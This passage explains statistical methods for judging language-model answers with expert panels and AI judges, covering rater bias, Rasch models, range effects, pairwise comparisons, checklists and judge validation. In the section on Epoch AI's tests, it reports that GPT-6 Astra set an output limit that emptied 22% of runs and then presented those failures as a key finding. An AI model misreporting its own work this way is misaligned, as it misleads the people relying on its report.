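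Suppose each expert also rates a shared set of answers, equal in number to those they rate alone. On the shared answers, the strict expert averages 3.5 and the lenient one 4.5. The ITU procedure estimates the strict expert's bias as −0.25, the average of −0.5 on the shared answers and 0 on the others, which is half the true bias. Li, Bampis and colleagues' method repeats the calculation with the corrected scores, so the estimate moves to −0.375, then −0.4375, and converges to −0.5. Both models then score 4.0, the correct score.

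Researchers with too few experts for a balanced design can still compare models fairly if enough answers go to more than one expert. They have to plan this overlap before the ratings begin.

### Giving inconsistent raters less weight

Li, Bampis and colleagues also weight each rater's corrected ratings by 1/v², where v is the typical size of that rater's noise, so a rater with twice the noise counts a quarter as much. Unlike subtracting bias alone, this weighting changes the means even when every rater has rated every answer.

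The weighted method works well when the noise comes from an error. In one Netflix data set, a software fault had shuffled the scores of four viewers. An older ITU rule, which discards raters who are often far from the mean, removed only three of the four, but the weighted method gave all four very little influence. Over 22 data sets, the average 95% interval was 0.65 points wide for the plain MOS and 0.54 for the weighted MOS.

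The weighting can be dangerous for factual answers because it can almost erase the one rating that might have warned a reader. Suppose one expert in a panel of five knows the latest guidelines and often rejects answers that the other four accept. The method would treat this expert as unreliable because their ratings deviate so much from the others. If their noise appears to be three times that of the others, each of their ratings gets a ninth of the weight of another expert's. An answer rated 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1 then scores (4 × 9 × 5 + 1) / 37 = 4.9 instead of 4.2, assuming no one has any bias to subtract.

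### Where a constant bias is the wrong model

A rater's bias can't stay the same near the ends of the scale, because someone who usually rates 0.6 points high can't give a perfect answer more than a 5. If all five experts give an answer a 5, subtracting their different biases creates disagreement where there was none. Janowski and Pinson found that when a clip's ratings had varied little, this correction often increased their spread.

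The model's bell-shaped noise could also push a rating past 5, which a real form doesn't allow. In *Generalized Score Distribution*, Janowski, Ćmiel and colleagues (2019) calculate what happens when people round such values to the nearest point on the scale. By their formulas, an item with a true quality of 5 and noise with a standard deviation of 1 would average only 4.62.

*A Scoring Model Considering the Variability of Subjects' Characteristics in Subjective Experiments* (Fotio Tiotsop, Servetti and Masala, 2023) proposes correcting the earlier model by applying rater bias only to items with a quality between 2 and 4 and making the noise proportional to (q − 1)(5 − q), where q is the quality. The noise is then largest in the middle of the scale and disappears at the ends. On four video data sets, the new model's quality estimates were close to those of the earlier model, but its intervals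 were narrower for very good and very bad clips.

The sharp cutoffs at 2 and 4 are crude, as Fotio Tiotsop and colleagues more or less admit. An answer with a quality of 3.9 would get the full correction and one with 4.1 would get none. Strong language models often score above 4, so this version would leave most of their ratings uncorrected.

Correcting each rater's scores by a single number fails more seriously when an expert's severity depends on the model. Suppose an expert dislikes model A's chatty style and takes a point off all its answers, but rates model B like everyone else. If the study has equally many answers from each model, the expert's ratings are about half a point too low on average. Correcting for this raises both models' ratings by the same amount, so the expert still rates A a full point too low relative to B.

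Experts' severity may also change as they work, for example if they become stricter after reading many similar answers. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticizes standard models for assuming that rating order makes no difference. Showing each expert the answers in a different random order keeps this drift from favoring one model.

### Many-facet Rasch models

Researchers in educational testing have worked on severe examiners for decades, and their usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model. It predicts the odds of each rating instead of the rating itself. In the version that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) use in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*,

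log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ.

Here Pₖ is the probability that a rater gives an answer the rating k, and the other symbols mean:

- θ: the quality of the answer
- δ: how hard it is to score well on the criterion, such as accuracy or coherence
- ρ: the severity of the rater
- τₖ: the threshold between ratings k − 1 and k, which can differ between raters

Suppose an average expert is equally likely to give an answer a 4 or a 5, so the odds of a 5 are 1 to 1. For an expert whose severity is one unit higher, the odds are e⁻¹ = 0.37 to 1, so this expert chooses the 5 only 27% of the time. If the answer is so good that the average expert's odds are 50 to 1, the severe expert's odds are still 18 to 1, a 95% chance of a 5. The same severity lowers the average rating by 0.23 points in the first case and 0.03 in the second, so the model needs no extra rule to reduce the effect of severity near the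 end of the scale. Like the ordered-probit model, it estimates the steps of the scale instead of assuming that they are equal.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to ratings that OpenAI had collected for news summaries. Fifteen trained raters had used a 1-to-7 scale to score summaries from 19 sources, most of them language models, on four criteria. Only 371 summaries had ratings from two or more people, but that was enough overlap to estimate the raters' severity. Three raters were clearly lenient and three severe. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale, a habit called centrality, which makes good and bad summaries look more alike.

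The correction changed the ranking of the systems. By plain averages, a model trained on example summaries from the same news source came second among the language models, ahead of one trained with human feedback. A Rasch-type model without rater terms already ranked the feedback-trained model above the other, and adding rater terms changed the ranking further. So some of the change came from treating the scale differently rather than from correcting for rater severity.

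The raters' severity also varied with the system they were rating. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish warn that many of these severity estimates are based on few ratings, so some of the variation may be due to chance. They tried to include the systems in a joint model, but the data were not sufficient to estimate it.

Most individual ratings are hard to predict, even with a good estimate of the rater's severity. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted a Rasch model to ratings that three experts and five online workers gave to 1,600 machine-written summaries. The model accounted for summary quality, rater severity and the criterion, but its typical error was still 0.89 points on a five-point scale. This agrees with the HealthBench result that the physician's identity explained little of the disagreement.

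Correcting for severity also doesn't remove other differences between online workers and experts. Cong and colleagues used a Rasch model to adjust human ratings for severity, then compared the resulting quality estimates with those from a panel of language models. The rank correlation was 0.41 with all eight human raters and 0.69 with the three experts alone.

*Rating the Raters* (2026) explains that when ratings fit a Rasch model poorly, Rasch specialists take the misfit as information about the raters, the criteria or the quality the study is meant to measure. Most statisticians would instead add terms until the model matched the data. The Rasch approach is useful for an expert panel, since an unexpected 1 from a usually lenient expert is a good reason to reread the answer.

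### What standardizing destroys

A quicker correction is to standardize each expert's ratings:

z = (rating − expert's mean) / expert's standard deviation

Standardizing each expert's ratings gives them a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This removes differences in severity between experts and adjusts for those who use only a small part of the scale. But Li and Bampis point out that it loses the original scale, so readers can't tell whether a model's answers were good or bad, only whether they were better than average for that study.

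Converting each expert's ratings to z-scores can also make a small difference look as large as a serious one. Suppose one expert rates five answers 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5, and another rates them 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1. Both have a mean of 4.2, but their population standard deviations are 0.4 and 1.6. The first expert's 5 becomes (5 − 4.2) / 0.4 = +2, and the second expert's 1 becomes (1 − 4.2) / 1.6 = −2. A one-point difference from the first expert's other ratings therefore counts as much as a four-point difference from the second expert's.

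Standardizing can erase the difference between models if different experts rated them. An expert who read only excellent answers and one who read only terrible answers both get a mean of 0, so the two models appear equal. Standardizing also fails for an expert who gave every answer the same rating, because it divides by the standard deviation, which is 0. Subtracting the bias is usually safer because it preserves the size of the differences between each expert's ratings.

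### Judges who each use the scale differently

Raters can also differ in ways that shifting or stretching their scores doesn't describe. One may give mostly 3s and a few 4s, while another divides the answers between 1s and 4s. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) found large differences of this kind among 24 professional annotators doing the same task.

The annotators rated 250 artificial conversations in which a chatbot helped with Microsoft's cloud software. Three of them judged each conversation on eight criteria, such as naturalness and the quality of citations, and rated overall satisfaction from 1 to 4. An OpenAI language model answered the same nine questions. Hashemi and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict each annotator's ratings from the model's answers. The network had a part shared by all annotators and a part specific to each one, so the network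 could learn how that person used the scale and which criteria they cared about.

With all nine questions, the typical error in predicting an annotator's overall rating was below 0.5 points, less than half the unadjusted language model's error. Learning from the overall question alone also helped, but the predictions were still poor. The ratings therefore seem to have depended on what annotators valued as well as how they used the numbers.

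A network like this could estimate how all 24 annotators would have rated every conversation, which would fill the gaps in an unbalanced design. It would be less suitable for ratings of correctness, because if one doctor regularly overlooks outdated doses, the network's predictions of that doctor's ratings would repeat the error.

### Biases that the whole panel shares

All these methods compare raters with one another, so they can't detect a bias that all the raters share. Li, Bampis and colleagues fix the panel's average bias at zero, because no one can tell from the ratings alone whether all the raters are lenient or the items are good. Adding more raters doesn't remove a shared bias, as the earlier example of the outdated drug dose showed.

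The effect of length is hard to measure because longer answers often contain more information. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people compared pairs of machine-written texts, one of which was meant to be better. That text was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, and people preferred it 66.9% of the time. If they had chosen the longer text purely for its length, they would have preferred it close to 99% of the time. But the result doesn't show whether they chose it for its length or its quality when they did prefer it.

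The researchers therefore regenerated the weaker text in each pair to make it longer than the better one, then asked some of the annotators to judge the pairs again. This doesn't isolate the effect of length, as the researchers acknowledge, because the new text may also contain more useful analysis. A cleaner test would add sentences that only repeat points already in the answer. If experts then rated the answer's correctness higher, length would be the only plausible reason.

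Language models that judge answers often favor longer ones. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a medical answer that was twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average and scored 0.59 points more, after adjusting for which model had written it. *AudioJudge* (2025) examined pairs of spoken chatbot replies that had received equal ratings, and all the models it tested preferred the longer reply. It cites earlier research that people also prefer longer replies when the content is equal. The figures for language models don't indicate how much length affects experts' ratings, since experts may be annoyed by padding or may take it for thoroughness.

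Experts who can see a model's name may rate the answer partly by its reputation. The six spine surgeons could see the names, and their ratings of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not detectably differ. Vu-Han and colleagues warn against concluding that the models were equally good. The surgeons may, for example, have expected more of GPT-4 and judged it more harshly.

Hiding the models' names prevents them from biasing the ratings but doesn't show how large the bias would be. To measure it, researchers could assign the names at random, so that half of the experts see an answer under the name of a famous model and half see the same answer under the name of an unknown one. The difference between the two groups' average ratings would be the effect of the name.

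**Fluency and confidence.** A good impression of one property can raise the rating of another, which researchers call a halo effect. It has long been a concern in essay marking, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looks for it in language models that do the marking. In an expert panel, the main danger is that clear and confident writing raises the ratings for correctness. Suppose each extra point of clarity adds a quarter of a point to the correctness rating. An answer with a clarity of 5 would then be rated half a point higher for correctness than an equally accurate one with a clarity of 3.

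A halo effect might explain why Bard's answer on modem steering scored as high as GPT-4's despite its incorrect justification. To test for one, researchers could write two versions of each answer with the same facts, one fluent and confident and the other plain and hesitant. Each expert would see only one version. Without a halo effect, the two versions should get equal ratings for correctness. Asking for separate ratings of clarity and correctness is not enough, because the same expert gives both.

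### The range effect

Raters tend to use much of the scale regardless of the quality of the answers in the test, so a middling answer scores higher among poor answers than among excellent ones. Telephone engineers warned about this range effect in 1988.

Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured this bias in a series of listening tests. They started with an older test in which 304 people rated speech from 187 sources, mostly computer voices and some human speakers. They kept the half of the sources with the higher original scores, then the better half of those, and so on, and had 200 new listeners rate the recordings from 1 to 5. Each listener took part in only one test.

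| Voices in the test | Listeners | Largest drop from the original MOS |
|---|---|---|
| 93 | 64 | 1.05 |
| 46 | 64 | 1.11 |
| 23 | 48 | 0.89 |
| 11 | 24 | 1.28 |

The voice that lost 1.28 points was the worst of the final eleven. Nobody gave any recording from these eleven voices a 1 in the original test, but many recordings got a 1 in the new test, where listeners heard nothing worse.

The new listeners may have been stricter in general, but that can't explain why a few of the best voices scored slightly higher than before. The largest rise was 0.15 points, for a professional audiobook reader. The listeners had spread the voices over more of the scale, but they still took absolute quality into account, since they gave high ratings more often than low ones.

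A narrow range also made differences easier to detect. Of the 55 pairs among the eleven best voices, only two differed significantly in the original test, but 25 did when listeners heard those voices alone. The rank correlation between the two tests was only 0.31, but the two pairs that had differed significantly in the original test kept their order, so that test had mostly been too imprecise to rank such similar voices.

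A panel that rates only a few strong chatbots may therefore be better at telling them apart, but the gaps between their scores may be larger than in a wider comparison. Adding very poor answers would push the strong chatbots' scores up and closer together.

Cooper and Yamagishi tested only speech, so their figures can't be applied directly to written answers. The effect could well be similar for clarity and usefulness, because an explanation seems clearer after a confusing one. It should be weaker for correctness if the scale labels describe specific faults. For example, an expert who knows the right dose can spot a wrong one without comparing answers. Ericsson's scale explained only its two ends, so it gave the experts less protection from the effect.

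Researchers could test for a range effect with very few extra ratings. They would randomly assign experts to two panels and give both panels the same middling answers, mixed with poor answers for one panel and excellent answers for the other. A difference between the panels' average ratings of the shared answers would be the range effect. Subtracting each expert's bias can't remove this effect within either panel, because all the experts on a panel have read the same surrounding answers.

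### Comparing scores across years

As models improve, the range effect can make an old model's score fall. In an example from Cooper and Yamagishi, the text-to-speech program Tacotron 2 had a MOS of 4.53 in its original 2018 paper, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. The listeners, sentences, training data and other parts of the system differed between studies, so it isn't certain that the range effect caused the drop. But listeners in the later studies had probably heard better voices in the same test.

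Cooper and Yamagishi also describe a more direct comparison, a repeat of a 2013 speech contest. When listeners rated three of the old systems together with four modern ones, the old systems' scores dropped by a full point. Their order stayed the same, but a difference between two of them was no longer significant, because the better voices had pushed their scores closer together at the lower end of the scale.

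For language models, the same effect could hide progress. If the best chatbot in a 2023 study and the best in a 2026 study both scored 4.5, the newer one may still be far better, since each panel compared answers from models of its own time. The effect could also exaggerate a decline. GPT-3.5 scored 2.9 in the Ericsson study, where experts read its answers beside those of GPT-4, and a panel that had seen only weaker models might have scored it higher.

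The remedy, as suggested earlier, is to have each new panel also rate some of the old answers. Researchers should choose questions whose correct answers haven't changed, or tell the experts which date to judge by. Otherwise an answer about 5G equipment that was correct in 2023 could lose points just because the equipment has changed.

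## What can be reported beside or instead of the average

Researchers who have computed a mean opinion score already know how many ratings fell on each point of the scale, so they can publish those counts with almost no extra work. The other alternatives require new work from the experts or use a language model to do most of it.

### The share of high and low ratings

Hofmann and Vairavamurthy (2024), in *Large language model doctor*, print a share beside every mean. They had GPT-4 write a short text for patients about each of five procedures in interventional radiology, such as a lung biopsy guided by a CT scan. Each text covered the risks, benefits and alternatives. Twenty-one physicians rated the five texts from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on five criteria, which makes 105 ratings per criterion:

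| Criterion | Mean | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.29 | 84% |
| Comprehensive | 3.85 | 71% |
| Readable for patients | 4.15 | 85% |
| Conversational in tone | 4.24 | 85% |
| Comfortable giving it to a patient | 3.82 | 67% |

The share of favorable ratings, 67%, is easier to act on than the mean of 3.82. A hospital could refuse to use any text unless at least 90% of its ratings are favorable, whereas a text that several physicians reject can still have a high mean. The share also depends only on the order of the labels, so unequal steps between them don't affect it. But it treats a 4 the same as a 5, and a 1 the same as a 3, which is why accuracy has the highest mean but not the highest share.

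The article doesn't give the share rated 1 or 2. Hofmann and Vairavamurthy write that a third of the physicians were not comfortable giving the texts to patients, but the other 33% includes any ratings of 3, which meant "neither agree nor disagree". Two very different sets of ratings fit the published mean and share for comfort:

| Rating | Mildest set | Harshest set |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 70 |
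| 4 | 54 | 0 |
| 3 | 35 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 0 | 19 |

The share of ratings that are objections (a 1 or 2) is zero in the mildest set and a third in the harshest. A column for this share in the article would have shown the actual figure. Readers can check it in the data, which Hofmann and Vairavamurthy have made public.

The percentages must also be shares of ratings, not of physicians, because no whole number out of 21 rounds to 84% or 85%, while 88 and 89 out of 105 do. The 35 comfort ratings below 4 could come from seven physicians who had doubts about every text, or from nearly all 21 having doubts about one or two. The texts seem to have mattered somewhat, since mean comfort ranged from 4.10 for the lung biopsy to 3.62 for placing and for removing a filter in a large vein. Ratings also varied with experience, falling by about 0.7 points for every 20 additional years of practice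 on the study's fitted line. A table of every rating, with an ID number for each physician, would let readers separate these effects.

Even detailed counts can't show whether the raters were right. A physician had checked the texts before the survey and found no false statements, yet about 17 of the 105 accuracy ratings were below 4. Some raters may have counted omissions as inaccuracy, or noticed an error that the physician missed. In the earlier example of the outdated drug dose, nine 5s and a 1 would at least show that one doctor disagreed, but if all ten doctors had learned only the old dose, the counts would not reveal the error.

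### Direct comparisons

An expert can read two answers to the same question and choose the better one, instead of rating answers one at a time. A severe expert and a lenient one can easily make the same choice, and neither has to decide what separates a 3 from a 4. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite research on machine translation in which people took longer and agreed less when they rated translations than when they ranked them.

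Researchers usually turn the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each language model a strength, and predicts that experts will prefer A's answer to B's with probability

P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ),

where a and b are the two strengths. If experts prefer A in 75 of 100 comparisons, the odds are 3 to 1, so a − b = ln 3 = 1.10. Suppose they also prefer B to model C in 60 of 100 comparisons, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The predicted odds for A against C are then 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 to 1, or 82%, although nobody has compared those two. This saves work, because a full comparison of four models takes six pairs per question and one of ten models takes 45. But the prediction can be badly wrong if experts judge different pairs on different grounds, for example A and B on completeness but A and C on style.

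ITU Recommendation P.800 also describes a comparison method, Comparison Category Rating, in which listeners hear two samples and rate the second against the first, from −3 (much worse) through 0 (about the same) to 3 (much better). One sample is the original recording and the other has passed through the system under test. Engineers reverse the order in half of the trials and adjust the signs before averaging, so that a habit of favoring the second sample cancels out. For chatbot answers, a scale like this would record how much better one answer is and let an expert rate two answers as equal. Like the mean opinion score, its average assumes that the steps between ratings are equal.

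A comparison can't show whether either answer is good. In the Bradley-Terry formula, adding the same number to every strength leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the scores have no fixed zero. When Soman and Ranjani H G asked for a router's operating conditions, all four chatbots gave wrong ranges. A panel could still have compared those answers, perhaps preferring the clearest, and one chatbot would have ranked first with a good win rate. The ranking wouldn't have shown that an engineer shouldn't rely on any of the four.

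The main machine-translation competition ranked systems by comparisons until 2016. Its organizers then tried ratings from 0 to 100, which put the systems in a very similar order. The ratings became the standard in 2017 because they also measured absolute quality, which comparisons do not. An expert study could keep the comparisons and ask whether each answer contains a serious error. Including a checked answer in the comparisons would show readers how often each model's answers beat it.

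Win counts also don't measure how badly an answer loses. Suppose model A's answer is slightly better on nine questions out of ten and dangerously wrong on the tenth. Experts who choose the better answer each time give A a 90% win rate, but most of them probably wouldn't want a patient to use A. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky raise this objection, along with a similar one to average ratings, and propose that people judge whole systems instead of individual answers.

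Their method, system-level probabilistic assessment, works as follows:

1. Each person reads several texts from every system, all written for the same prompts.
2. For each pair of systems, the person estimates the chance, from 0 to 100%, that one is the better writer.
3. The researchers may also ask the question the other way round, and leave out anyone whose two estimates add up to more than 110%.
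4. They average the estimates and test whether the result differs from 50%.

Readers who care about the worst text can now give it as much weight as they like, and those who care about typical quality can give it less. In the GPT-3 story experiment described earlier, the online workers put the chance that each version was better than the next smaller one at 69%, 63% and 58% on average, from the smallest pair to the largest. They put the chance that the human writer was better at 58% against the smallest version and 54% against the largest. Of all these figures, only the 54% was not significantly different from 50%.

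The new method confirmed all five expected results and average ratings confirmed only two, but that gap depends partly on the significance threshold. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky counted results at the 10% level. The new method's result favoring the human over the smallest version reached only that level, and so did the unexpected result that average ratings favored the largest version over the human. At the more usual 5% level, the new method would have confirmed four expected results and average ratings three.

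The number of texts per person also matters. In a second experiment, with computer-generated images, people who saw one image from each system were surprisingly sure of their choice, probably because they hadn't seen how much the quality varied. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend at least four examples per system.

A practical drawback of the method for a small expert panel is that each expert gives only one number per pair of models, however many answers they read. If five experts estimate 55%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 80%, the mean is 66% and the usual 95% margin is about 12 points. The estimates also measure how sure the experts are that one model is better, not how much better it is, so a model that is slightly but reliably better could get 95%. Nor do they show whether either model is safe, since a panel could report a clear preference for the less dangerous of two dangerous chatbots.

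### Checklists and pass marks

A checklist replaces the overall rating with specific criteria that an answer either meets or doesn't. In OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation and assigned points to each criterion, with negative points for things a response should not do.

For the question about a drug's maximum dose, an invented checklist might look like this:

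| Criterion | Points | Met by the outdated answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the maximum dose in the current guideline | 5 | No |
| Explains who should take less | 2 | Yes |
| Names the main side effects | 2 | Yes |
| Explains when to see a doctor | 1 | Yes |

The answer scores 5 out of 10 against the criteria, whereas the ten doctors gave it a mean of 4.6 out of 5. The nine who had learned the old dose would now see the right one in the criteria, so one expert who writes or checks the criteria can correct the whole panel. Readers can also see what the answer got wrong.

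The points for each criterion are still a matter of choice, like the values of a rating scale. If each criterion were worth one point, the same answer would score 75%. Experts also have to write criteria for every question, which may take longer than rating a few answers, but they can reuse the list for any number of models. They can still disagree over whether an answer meets a criterion, as HealthBench physicians did in more than a fifth of cases. An answer can also meet every criterion and still contain dangerous advice that nobody foresaw, so a checklist should end with a question about any other false or harmful statements.

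The average score from even a well-made checklist can mislead if the work has to be complete before anyone can use it. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six language models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, in five areas ranging from graphic design to planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

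In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders used the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work, and a model's score was the share of criteria it met. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Only a score of 100% would have meant that Epoch AI could hand over the task, and it would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

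The criteria a model misses can matter more than the ones it meets. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who relied on its report would have drawn a false conclusion, however many other criteria the report met.

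An average of 65% doesn't show how many tasks a model finished. On ten tasks with ten criteria each, a model that meets six or seven criteria on every task can score 65% without finishing any. Another model could get the same score by meeting all ten criteria on six tasks and five of the forty criteria on the other four. An employer could give the second model six of the ten jobs, so researchers should publish the number of tasks finished beside the average.

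In a newer test with the same result, none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even the two at the top of its index of general capabilities (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

A pass mark gives a model no credit for progress until the model reaches it, so a draft that needs five minutes of correction counts the same as a useless one. The choice of tasks also affects the number of passes. Before it published the October results, Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. The remaining tasks were therefore harder than the group's work as a whole. Eleven tasks is also a very small sample, and a model that could pass 24% of such tasks would still fail all eleven about one time in twenty.

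### Language models that give the ratings

The largest change is to have a language model rate the answers. Researchers give it the question, the answer and a description of the scale, and it returns a number. It can rate thousands of answers in a day, but researchers first have to check its ratings against those of experts.

There are at least three things to check: whether the model gives the same rating when it reads the same text again, whether it puts the answers in the experts' order, and whether its ratings are at the experts' level. Kiuchi and colleagues found that these can differ widely. They had four language models rate the 18 counseling sessions that their expert panel had rated, three times each on all five scales. The table gives the mean ratings of overall quality for each version of the AI counselor, along with each judge's average distance from the panel's mean over all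 five scales:

| Rater | GPT-4-turbo, minimal instructions | GPT-4-turbo, structured instructions | Claude 3 Opus, structured instructions | Average distance from panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 2.39 | 3.22 | 3.25 | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 | 4.36 | 0.60 |
| Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 | 4.53 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 | 4.69 | 1.04 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 | 5.00 | 1.21 |

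All four judges overrated overall quality, by an average of 1.17 to 1.93 points. Subtracting a fixed amount would not correct this, because three of them also rated the counselor with minimal instructions above the same model with structured ones, while the experts rated the minimal version 0.83 points lower. A researcher who relied on any of those three judges could have concluded that the structured instructions did not help.

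The judges did better on some of the narrower scales. Claude Opus 4.8's ratings for partnership and for encouraging talk of change were, on average, within 0.1 points of the panel's. Its overall rating was further from the panel's, so passing the check on one scale doesn't qualify a judge for another.

Repeatability did not indicate accuracy. The reliability of a single run ranged from 0.33 to 0.96, depending on the judge and the scale, and even very steady ratings could be far from the panel's. The judges' stated reasons suggest that this happened because they consistently valued different qualities than the experts did. They often rewarded respectful wording, an orderly structure and quick progress toward a plan, while the experts complained of shallow responses to emotion and too much direction.

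Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, tested a judge on a different task. Five language models each wrote one-sentence interpretations of what people meant in interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all 3,560 interpretations, and three trained evaluators rated a sample of 60 on a scale from 1 to 5. The judge's combined score was higher than the evaluators' for every model, by an average of 0.91 points after conversion to the same scale.

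The rank correlation between the two sets of model averages was 0.60, but with only five models, a correlation that far from zero would often arise by chance (p = 0.28). The judge ranked the evaluators' favorite, GPT-5.1, only third. Han and colleagues suggest using such judges to eliminate weak models, since the judge and the evaluators had the same two models at the bottom. This is weak evidence, because two random rankings of five models would agree on the bottom two one time in ten. One of the two, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also often broke off in the middle of a sentence, which is an easy fault to spot.

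Scores for single interpretations reveal more about the judge than the averages do. One speaker said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot". A model interpreted this as astonishment, and the evaluators gave the interpretation an average of 4.89. The judge gave it only 2 for faithfulness, on the grounds that the speaker had not explicitly said so. Another model turned a few hesitant words about being a math teacher into a claim of extensive experience. The evaluators gave that interpretation 2.22, and the judge gave it a full 5. The judge also gave the maximum coherence score to 59 of the 60 sampled interpretations, so that score was almost useless for distinguishing them.

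### What a correlation with the mean leaves out

A judge can match the panel's means closely even when the experts disagree, because averaging removes most of their disagreement. If five experts rate one answer 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5 and another 1, 5, 5, 5 and 5, both answers average 4.2. A judge that gives both a 4.2 would have a reported error of zero, even though one expert gave the second answer a 1.

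The size of the effect follows from the reliability formula used earlier to choose the number of experts. In the counseling study, the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.20 to 0.26 on four of the scales. If it is 0.25, an ideal judge, whose scores always equal the average that all such experts would give, would have a correlation of about √0.25 = 0.50 with one expert's ratings. For the mean of nine experts, the typical number per session, the reliability is 9 × 0.25 / (1 + 8 × 0.25) = 0.75, so the correlation would be about √0.75 = 0.87. The second correlation is higher only because the ratings are averaged. A reader who saw only the 0.87 might wrongly assume that the judge would usually agree with their own counselor.

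The same calculation limits what researchers can conclude from a low correlation. On the fifth scale, which rated how well the counselor handled arguments against change, the reliability of one expert was 0.03. The simulated clients rarely resisted, so the experts had little to judge. With nine experts, the mean has a reliability of about 0.22, so even an ideal judge would reach a correlation of only 0.47. A low correlation on this scale could therefore come from noise in the experts' ratings as much as from the judge's errors, although chance can't easily explain why all four judges scored about a point or more too high.

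Researchers can make the check more informative by leaving out one expert at a time and correlating both that expert's ratings and the judge's with the mean of the remaining experts. If the judge's correlation is about as high as the typical expert's, the judge may be a reasonable substitute for one more expert, but not for the whole panel. The judge's errors on answers that split the experts are worth reporting separately.

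The most useful way to test the judge on correctness is to give it the test suggested earlier for expert panels, which uses checked answers and copies with errors inserted. This test doesn't use the panel's average. A judge that misses the errors can't replace experts in judging correctness, however closely its other ratings follow theirs.
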